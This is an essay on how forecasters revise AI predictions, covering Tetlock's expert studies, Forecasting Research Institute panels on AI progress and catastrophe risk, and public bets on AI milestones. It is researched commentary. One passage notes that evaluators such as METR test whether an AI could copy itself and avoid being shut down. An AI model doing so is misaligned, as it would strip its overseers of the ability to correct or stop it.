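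Any of these defences can be true. Events given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten, and a forecast can miss by a month. A single case rarely shows whether a defence is honest, but a record of many predictions can. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for near misses and for mistakes on the side of caution, and hedgehogs still did worse. Long-term trends can't excuse hedgehogs in general, because they held opposing ideologies and only a few of them could have been right about where the world was heading.

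The experts also wanted credit for their own near misses, but hardly any of them gave the same credit to rivals whose predictions had failed. An outsider can check AI commentators for the same bias. Someone who says their forecast of a breakthrough was only a year out should give equal credit to a sceptic whose predicted slowdown nearly happened.

"The right mistake" can be a sound defence of a safeguard, but it is a bad defence of a risk estimate. A person who thought a catastrophe had a 5% chance may have been right to want precautions even though nothing happened. If that person had said 60% to be on the safe side, the estimate would have been wrong from the start and would have misinformed anyone who relied on it.

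Forecasters can also hold on to a whole theory no matter what happens. Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, recalls that in the 1980s liberal political advisers were sure that President Reagan was a dangerous fool, and conservative advisers were sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise and the Soviet collapse embarrassed both groups, and both explained their errors away.

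### Objections to the expert study

Tetlock's scores may be unfair to the experts. Collins points out that they were filling in a survey, probably often off the top of their heads, with no risk of public shaming. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the questions were so hard, and the possible answers so narrow, that guessing did better than it should have. If the experts didn't take the exercise seriously, their failure to update may be partly due to a lack of effort.

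The economist John Cochrane objected that nobody can do well at forecasts of this kind. According to Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011), he thinks hedgehogs do best at conditional forecasts, such as how much the economy would grow if the government spent a given amount. Many claims about AI risk are also conditional, for example that a certain kind of system would be dangerous without certain safeguards. An expert could be good at making these claims but bad at predicting dates. But a conditional claim is tested only when its condition is met, so its author can go uncorrected for even longer.

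Open-mindedness can also make forecasts less accurate. When Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added to 1, as they should. He then divided the question into many detailed scenarios, with different election results, referendums and economic conditions. The probabilities now added to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes, the more open-minded experts. Even after the foxes scaled their answers back to a total of 1, their accuracy was down to the hedgehogs' level. Detailed stories about how AI could go wrong might have the same effect on open-minded readers, who may find each story plausible and overestimate the total risk.

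Tetlock did not assign people to be foxes or hedgehogs, so hedgehogs, the people with one big idea, may attract more public attention and also learn more slowly without the attention causing the slowness. The experts also made their excuses to a researcher, outside any public argument. This suggests they were protecting their self-image more than responding to an audience, although they also had professional reputations and may have cared what a fellow academic thought of them.

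### Which setting is most like the argument about AI

| | Stock analysts | Tournament forecasters | Tetlock's experts | Public argument about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the answer | Three months to a year | Median question open 81 days | Often years | Months for test results, years or decades for danger |
| Who sees the forecast | Clients and rivals | The organisers | The researchers | Anyone |
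| Cost of a bad forecast | Lower standing with clients | A lower ranking | Almost none | Possibly readers, funding or a job |
| Room for excuses | Little | Little | A lot | Little for test results, a lot for danger |

Tetlock's experts are the closest comparison to AI commentators, especially in arguments about danger. They dealt with large questions that took years to settle, and the outcomes could be explained in several ways. The main difference is that AI commentators make their claims in public. Tetlock's figures may understate how strongly commentators resist changing their minds, because commentators also have an audience to face. The figures may also overstate this resistance, because people whose income depends on being right might think harder than people filling in a survey.

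Analysts who forecast earnings still under-react after large misses, even though they have an audience, fast results and clients who seem to dislike stubbornness. Those clients can lose money on a bad forecast, so they have a reason to check it, whereas most readers of an AI commentator lose nothing when a prediction fails and have little reason to go back to it. Claims about what AI systems can do on published tests are more like earnings forecasts, because the result arrives soon and is hard to explain away, so commentators will probably correct those claims faster than their risk estimates.

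The public also doesn't hear from a random selection of experts. According to CXO Advisory's summary, the media prefer decisive, flamboyant hedgehogs to foxes, who hedge. If the same is true of AI coverage, the best-known people on both sides will tend to be those who learn least from being wrong, even if publicity doesn't affect anyone's judgment.

Averaging forecasts reduces the effect of individual errors. Tetlock found that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because the hedgehogs' extreme errors cancelled out. This works only when many people give numerical forecasts on the same question, which they are seldom asked to do in interviews and opinion columns.

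## Panels that asked the same people about AI progress and AI danger

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock, has spent several years collecting the numerical forecasts that interviews and opinion columns leave out. It asks specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, about both AI progress and AI danger. Most of its superforecasters ranked in the top 2% in a year of the US intelligence forecasting tournament. Because the same people answer both kinds of question, researchers can check whether those who misjudged progress also judge danger differently, and whether changing one judgment changes the other.

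### The 2022 tournament and its first answers

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, some of which would resolve within a few years and others not until 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions that had resolved by 2025.

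Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on each of four measures.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
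| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The last column is a likelihood ratio. Someone who thought in 2022 that the two groups were equally likely to be right about AI should now favour the experts' view by at least 2 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this assumes the results are independent. A single improvement in language models can raise several test scores at once, so the right figure lies somewhere between the two.

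The superforecasters' doubts about rapid change helped them more on climate technology than on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million respectively. A commentator who always discounts specialists' enthusiasm would have looked right about hydrogen and wrong about AI.

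Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

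The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run risk estimates deserve trust. It sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. With 169 people, a weak correlation of about 0.1 could have gone unnoticed. The accuracy scores also mix AI with hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so a cautious forecaster could have lost points on one subject and regained them on another. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that people who were right about progress are more trustworthy about danger. The outcome of a bet on fast progress doesn't show whether the bettor's warnings or reassurances about catastrophe are sound.

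The participants gave their risk estimates in 2022, before any of these AI results, so the tournament can't show whether the superforecasters raised theirs after being wrong about progress, or whether they should have.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and had them work on the disagreement together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call this an adversarial collaboration, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were domain experts whom staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended. (Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement in which concern about AI risk is common.)

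Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting, and talking online and on video calls, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

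The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%, which lowered their odds by a quarter. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, which raised their odds by a factor of 1.2. In the debating study, people moved by a factor of about 1.15 after preparing an arbitrary case for 15 minutes. Dozens of hours with well-informed opponents therefore had roughly the same effect as that short exercise.

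Even these small changes may have had little to do with the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to policymakers and the public taking AI risk more seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. The institute had also selected people for their opposing views, so anyone whose estimate happened to be unusually high or low at recruitment would tend to give a more moderate one later, whatever they had heard in between.

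The 22 participants may have had good reason to keep their views, beyond wanting to defend their positions. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the lack of movement. By 2023, a specialist in AI risk and a diligent superforecaster had probably already met most of the arguments, and Bayes' rule doesn't require anyone to change their view on hearing a familiar argument again. A participant might reasonably have moved on learning that an intelligent, well-informed person still disagreed after all this, but everybody knew about the disagreement before they signed up.

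The groups also started from different worldviews. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. It also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted.

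The project's more useful product is a list of "cruxes", questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would change each person's risk estimate the most. The institute gives two equivalent cases to show how strong the better cruxes were.

- A concerned person at 25% thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. Their risk estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't.
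- A sceptic at 1% also gives an event a 20% chance. Their estimate would rise to 3.37% if it happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't.

In both cases the two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the present one (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). They have to, because a person who expects the evidence to raise their estimate on average ought to raise it now. The numbers also show how strong each person thinks the evidence would be. For the sceptic, the event is about 3.5 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. For the concerned person, the other event is about a fifth as likely. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for a piece of AI news. Here people give their own in advance, so in 2030 the institute can compare what they said they would conclude with what they do conclude, and someone who said they would move to 3.37%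 but stays at 1% will need to explain the difference.

One of the strongest cruxes for both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only 5%. The institute remarks that if a single question could settle such a dispute, people would already disagree less.

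Apart from that, the two groups were looking for different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI did not seem to be strong cruxes for either group. When a sceptical public figure concedes that AI has progressed faster than expected but keeps the same risk estimate, an observer may suspect face-saving. The sceptics in this study, however, had already said in 2023 that such news would not move them much, so they did not invent that position afterwards, though they may have been wrong to hold it.

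Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks people would probably take such a change as a sign that trusted colleagues had learned something new, though they could also simply be deferring to them. If they do take it as a sign, a respected figure who keeps a public position to protect an old claim may mislead colleagues as well as themselves, because colleagues may infer that the evidence for changing it is weak.

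The two groups also disagreed less about what to do than their risk estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a large fall in population or in wellbeing, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics expected the danger much later, putting the date when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future at 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. One sceptic compared a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die with a 25% chance, and wrote that "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

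### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament and the collaboration each lasted a few months. To see how people respond to news, the institute set up a panel that answers five or six new questions roughly every month, starting in June 2025 and continuing for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys, which drew answers from 339 experts (119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The four groups of experts gave broadly similar forecasts.

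Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of participation, and there are prizes for accurate forecasts and well-written reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The questions have detailed resolution criteria, so forecasters cannot easily reinterpret them later.

People who agree to join such a panel differ from those who don't. About 28% of the experts who answered had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the main results hardly changed. But weighting can correct only for recorded characteristics, and these don't include whether a person has a well-known public position on AI. People who have one may be more or less willing to join than others.

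About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so the experts had plenty of room to change their minds. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30% and another quarter above 81%. Surveys taken after such a question resolves can show whether the experts who had thought the outcome unlikely revise their other forecasts of AI progress more than the rest do, as Bayes' rule would generally require.

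The panel's eighth survey was the first to repeat a question. In the summer of 2025 and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026, panellists estimated how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, and of members of the public.

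| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A crude model shows roughly how much evidence a shift of a fifth of a level represents. Suppose everyone divides their belief between levels 7 and 9 only. The average expert then went from 43% to 53% on level 9, which corresponds to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The average superforecaster went from 25% to about 44%, a ratio of 2.4, and the public went from 9% to 12.5%, a ratio of 1.4. In this model, the public seems to have barely moved mostly because it put so little belief in level 9 to begin with. Panellists actually spread their belief over many levels, so these ratios show only that nine months of AI news had a modest effect on most people and a stronger one on superforecasters.

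Nobody can say whether that was the right amount, since reasonable people differ about how much the news mattered. The averages also hide large changes in both directions. Of those who answered twice, 15% raised their answer by more than a full level and 11% lowered it by as much. Some of the people who went down may have had good reasons, but when large changes nearly cancel out like this, many of them are probably noise from people answering a vague question differently on different days. A researcher who followed a single panellist or famous commentator could easily mistake this noise for stubbornness or panic.

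The superforecasters had closed about half of their gap with the experts and had overtaken them on some questions. METR measures the length of software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that AI can complete with 80% reliability. The median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. When the survey opened, the figure was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3.4 from experts. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panellists had raised their expectations, and most of the progress they foresaw for the rest of the year happened within three weeks.

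A group of superforecasters underestimated AI progress in 2022. In 2025 and 2026, the superforecasters on the panel changed their forecasts more than the experts did. If being wrong mainly made people defend their earlier views, one would expect the opposite. They may have learned from the 2025 accuracy report that superforecasters had underestimated AI. The larger change doesn't show that they moved far enough.

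### Risk estimates under slow and rapid progress

The ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, asked panellists to estimate the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They gave one estimate supposing slow AI progress up to 2030 and another supposing rapid progress. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and under rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans in cognitive and physical tasks. The first two columns of figures below are for the median expert and come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The third is for experts whose question specified no scenario and comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

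| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No scenario specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

These figures allow a rough calculation of how far a change of mind about progress should change a risk estimate. Suppose a person gives rapid progress a 10% chance and shares the median expert's view of the danger in both cases. Their estimate of catastrophe by 2100 should be

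0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

Impressive news then raises their probability of rapid progress to 50%. Their estimate should become

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%

A person whose belief in rapid progress has risen fivefold should therefore roughly double their risk estimate. Someone who leaves it at 2.8% has either changed their mind about how dangerous rapid progress would be or failed to apply their own estimates. Someone who jumps to 25% can't justify it by the news about progress alone, because their estimate would be only 10% even if they were certain of rapid progress.

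The calculation is only a guide, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the risk at 1%, 2% and 8% under slow progress and, in the same order, at 4%, 20% and 10% under rapid progress. The medians are 2% and 10%, as in the real survey, and averaging them gives 6%. But averaging each expert's own two answers gives 2.5%, 11% and 9%, and the median of those is 9%.

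A middle scenario would also change the result. The panel's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and if the ninth used a similar set, some of the probability belongs on moderate progress. If moderate progress carries a 5% risk, which is a guess, a person who puts 60% on slow, 30% on moderate and 10% on rapid would estimate the risk at 3.7%. If rapid rises to 50% and the other two shrink in proportion, the estimate becomes 6.5%, a smaller proportional increase than without the middle scenario.

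The experts' own answers provide a further check on the illustration. A median expert who considered only slow and rapid progress would need to give rapid progress a probability of about 24% to get the 2030 figure in the last column, 25% to get the 2050 figure and 38% to get the 2100 figure. One person should have a single probability, so the medians don't fit together exactly, but they are close enough for the illustration to be somewhat useful.

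In their written reasons for linking speed to danger, optimists and pessimists among the experts agreed that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven disaster would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%.

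Higher expectations of progress can also make a person more hopeful. The tenth survey, in June and July 2026, asked about benefits, again under slow and rapid progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Life expectancy in the United States would reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Forecasts of average life satisfaction barely differed between the two. Someone who accepts the panel's forecasts and comes to expect rapid progress should expect both a higher risk of catastrophe and over a million fewer deaths a year from the three diseases. That person could consistently become more worried about AI and less willing to slow it down.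 A critic who knew only their opinion of a proposed law couldn't tell whether they had reasoned this way or were just being loyal to an old position.

The institute has also started to ask AI models the same kind of question. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models for an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, the last two well above the human experts' figures. When each model assumed faster growth in AI capabilities than it had forecast, its estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. The models are an imperfect comparison group for people who have bet publicly on AI, even though they have no investments or reputations at stake. They learned from text written by people who do, AI companies trained them, and their answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

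### A question about what other panellists will say

The probability of rapid progress in that illustration is invented, and the panel's own figure can't replace it. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. But the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030. Yarrow Bouchard noticed the mismatch, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how much it matters.

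Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if it happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%, well above the expert's own 23% for rapid progress. The survey's question was harder still because it asked for a share of people. In titotal's example, the best answer would be about 35% if the institute scores squared errors, as it does, and about 20% if it scored absolute errors. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

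Running the first example backwards shows how large the uncertainty is. An expert who answered 23%, with the same view of the panel's reliability, would have their own probability of rapid progress of only about 4%. With the conditional estimates from the ninth survey, the 4% implies a risk of about 2.3% by 2100, while taking the 23% at face value gives 3.8%.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording, and its *Introducing LEAP* now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute also defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, while a question about the panel's vote has a definite answer that it can score. It regards the effect on its main findings as small, which is fair because the error concerned one question of 18.

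Bouchard also criticised the slow scenario, which includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Bouchard thinks this is already very optimistic, and that offering it as the lowest option pulls people's answers upwards. If so, a panellist who expects AI to stall has no scenario to choose, and estimates of danger "under slow progress" are for a world where AI progresses quite a lot.

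Asking people to predict what others will say may help in studying distortion. Researchers sometimes word questions this way so that respondents can report an awkward truth without presenting it as their own view. A scientist who has called rapid progress a fantasy might find it easier to predict that colleagues will choose "rapid" than to choose it themselves. But the answer would mix the scientist's view of AI with their view of the colleagues, and one number can't separate the two. titotal suggests asking respondents for their own answer as well as the panel's verdict. The difference between the two answers could then provide information about both views.

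People can still disagree about who was right when a forecasting question has precise terms. In the ninth survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered an end to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because the models had already been released. Anyone who had predicted a restriction that summer was wrong under the survey's terms but could fairly claim to have anticipated the order.

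### Answers without names

The public cannot see how most people in these studies answered individually. The institute publishes medians and averages, and it changed the spelling in quotations from the adversarial collaboration to American English so that nobody could identify a British participant. Other expert surveys also keep answers anonymous. MIT Sloan describes a late 2025 study of AI risks that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds. The organisers collected every contribution anonymously and reported only group results.

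An anonymous forecast doesn't count as a public bet here because it ties nobody's reputation to a claim. If the effect arises because people repeat old claims to look competent, it should vanish in an anonymous survey, while dissonance and wishful thinking would still operate. The panels therefore can't measure the influence of an audience, but they can provide part of the comparison needed to study public bets. If a well-known commentator answered the same impact question in the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, a researcher could compare the change with the averages of 0.20 and 0.39.

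Panellists who are anonymous to the public can still become committed to their forecasts. They write out their reasons, and the institute knows who they are because it pays them. In the experiment by Deutsch and Gerard, students stuck more closely to an answer if they had written it down, even on an erasable pad. In the debating study, people who thought up arguments for a side came to believe it more. A panellist who has twice explained in writing why AI will disappoint could be affected in both ways, even if no outsider reads the explanations. In the adversarial collaboration, the two sides barely moved even though the public wasn't watching, but each participant did have to face 21 others.

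The larger change among superforecasters would fit the idea that public commitment makes people slower to change their views. Many of the experts have published on AI for years, whereas a superforecaster's reputation rests on accuracy over many subjects. But experts probably knew more about AI in 2025, so the following nine months would have surprised them less, and they should have changed their views less even without a public position to defend. The groups differ in too many ways to choose between these explanations.

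The institute could use the panel to separate them by comparing experts who have taken a prominent public position on AI progress with experts of the same profession and the same starting forecast who have not. It would need to identify those positions from what people published before the first survey, because the news may have caused any position taken later. The panel includes 12 people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, so some suitable subjects are already taking part.

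## Public wagers on AI and what the bettors said afterwards

Bettors' statements are public, unlike the panels' anonymous answers, so anyone can compare what they said before and after the result. In every wager on AI progress conceded so far, the people who expected slower progress lost. Other wagers run until 2027, 2030 or later.

### Seven milestones in 2022

Barnett and Besiroglu answered the 2022 post about extremely dangerous AI arriving within three to seven years by listing seven milestones and betting that AI would reach at most one of them by a set deadline. They offered even odds for January 1, 2026, and a reader, Tomás B., took the bet at $500 a side. They asked for 3-to-1 odds in their favor for January 1, 2030, and another reader, Nathan Helm-Burger, staked $1,500 against their $500.

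As soon as they had agreed on the 2030 wager, Barnett said he would probably lose it. He took it because the odds made it worthwhile if his chance of winning was above 25%. He also said in advance that these bets did not mean he expected AGI soon, since he saw "a huge gap" between good test scores and a large effect on the economy.

Later in 2022 a Google model, Minerva, scored above 50% on the MATH test, one of the seven milestones. Barnett then gave himself about a 50% chance of winning the 2026 wager and 25% for the 2030 one, the odds at which he would expect to break even on each. He attributed most of the change to the test. People had described MATH as hard, but when he downloaded the problems he found that many were routine. His median date for AGI moved by only a few years.

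Before conceding, he went back over all seven milestones.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Above 80% in every subject of MMLU | The trend pointed past 90% within a few years |
| One model trained with 10³⁰ calculations, or on $1 billion of computing | The trend would get there in about three and a half years |
| Above 90% on MATH | About 80% of the problems needed no real insight |
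| Above 80% on APPS, a set of programming problems | Faulty programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the mathematical olympiad | He had probably relied on an exaggerated idea of the difficulty |
| A robot that handles the dishes at nearly human speed | He still thought he was right to doubt it |
| A Tesla that drives 100,000 miles with less than one major mistake | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

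Barnett wrote that he was "quite shocked" he had not noticed the poor reasoning behind almost every prediction. He conceded on March 16, 2023, almost three years before the first deadline. At the time, he still doubted that any AI had met even the MMLU milestone. Besiroglu conceded on December 23, 2023, in a one-line update to the original offer.

Barnett moved his median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. One reader thought he should go further, arguing that the wager was supposed to test whether dangerous AI was three to seven years away, so losing it should make Barnett believe that it was. Barnett replied that impressive software could still take decades to change human life, because regulation or war might delay the change. He apparently also wrote "my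 AI timelines were simply too long" in a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

In 2022 the two men feared that the post's call for an alarm would push leaders of the effective altruism movement into something "hasty and ill-considered". Neither Barnett's retrospective nor either man's concession mentions that fear. The reader's argument doesn't settle whether it was justified, because a score on MATH is weak evidence of whether AI is dangerous, and the seven years don't run out until 2029. Barnett has since discussed the future of AI, including in a podcast for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Its summary describes a move away from "utopia vs. doom" narratives towards economic forces.

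In March 2025, fifteen months after conceding that he had expected too little from AI, Besiroglu made his next wager, betting Litt that AI would write first-rate mathematics by 2030.

### Litt's change of mind

When Litt offered Besiroglu three-to-one odds, he thought it quite likely that AI would help with an *Annals* paper by 2030 and "quite unlikely" that it would write one alone. He expected AI to produce high-quality research within a couple of decades. In an interview that Epoch AI published in January 2026, he still said that the hardest problems AI could solve were at about the level of a student competition. He doubted that it had raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a per cent or two, and said that models had not really solved anything that required creativity.

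In the same interview he described how people who judge AI end up moving the goalposts, because once a model has found a proof, it is easy to decide that the problem wasn't hard. Litt was the judge in his own wager, so he could have done this himself, but he had already written in 2025 that he would lean towards giving Besiroglu the win if the situation was unclear.

Soon afterwards a group of mathematicians called First Proof published ten lemmas (small results that help to prove larger ones) from their own unreleased papers, and gave AI companies and anyone else a week to prove them. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google DeepMind's appeared to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of the six. Litt said the results were better than he had expected. He wrote "I now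 expect to lose this bet" in the February 2026 statement that Marginal Revolution quotes. He also thought he had misjudged the existing models, and that this had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content.

He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI announced new results on ten open problems. He told Be Giant that he had been wrong about both the timelines and how the models would succeed. He had assumed that an AI that could write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, the models did excellent work in a small part of mathematics, and made up for the human skills they lacked by being far better than people at other things. He said he would have preferred to win the money, but that his losing was probably better for science.

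A month after the concession, Litt was still stressing what AI cannot do. In *Daniel Litt*, a podcast for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Li and Litt (2026) discussed the models' weakness at intuition, building theories and choosing the right questions. This is consistent with the concession, since he had never said that the models could do everything.

In 2025 Litt had also said that if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, on its own before 2030, that alone should lead people to expect Besiroglu to win. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported in November that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had obtained a proof with Anthropic's models, along with 17.4 million lines of code that let a computer check it. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the model Claude to the right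 approach before it "far outpaced" him. Strictly, the proof might therefore not count as the AI's own, but this didn't affect the bet because Litt had conceded three months earlier.

None of these statements is about catastrophe or safeguards. When Litt conceded, the only danger he mentioned was that universities and funders might fail to adapt. Besiroglu's published terms and comments are only about capability.

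### Olympiad gold

Christiano and Yudkowsky made competing published forecasts rather than a bet, in the terms used here, because they put no money on their disagreement, though both men's readers treated it as a bet. They disagreed about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps, and took a long time to find a question on which their views led to different predictions. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI could win gold under contest conditions in any year from 2022 to 2025, and less than 4% that one could solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave more than 16% for gold.

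Christiano calculated how the result should affect his and Yudkowsky's credibility. If an AI won gold, someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, because Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability (16% against 8%). If no AI won gold, that person should trust Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92% against 84%). One reader objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question, so the result should count for less. Christiano largely agreed and moved the calculation to a footnote.

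In July 2025 experimental systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this revealed little about progress. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated the difficulty of the five solved problems between 5 and 25. A Google system had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and another had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The sixth problem was rated 50, and no system came close to solving it. The contest therefore placed the hardest problems AI could solve somewhere between medium and extremely hard, which people already knew. The systems' reliability was new, since each had one attempt and left no gaps in its five proofs.

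Epoch AI's argument concerns what people learned in July 2025 compared with what they knew in June. Christiano and Yudkowsky had made their forecasts more than three years earlier, when AI was nowhere near this level. If people learned little from the contest itself, that was because they had seen AI improve gradually in the years between, and Christiano's 8% still looks too low. The domain experts in the 2022 tournament had been about equally doubtful. But the result was partly luck. An olympiad usually has two hard problems, and in a normal year the same systems might have solved only four problems and missed gold.

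Christiano had said beforehand that if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is almost exactly what happened, he would revise his view in the direction he had described, but by less. In 2025, readers of the discussion where the two men had recorded their forecasts argued about whether the result met the terms, but neither man said there how much it had changed his view. The forecasts did not cover danger or safeguards.

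Yudkowsky linked the Riemann proof to danger in November 2026. Mowshowitz quotes him comparing it to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon but was made by a process that might soon produce one. Yudkowsky also allowed that before the proof, people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, which is close to Epoch AI's complaint about the olympiad.

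### Caplan's exams and the end of the world

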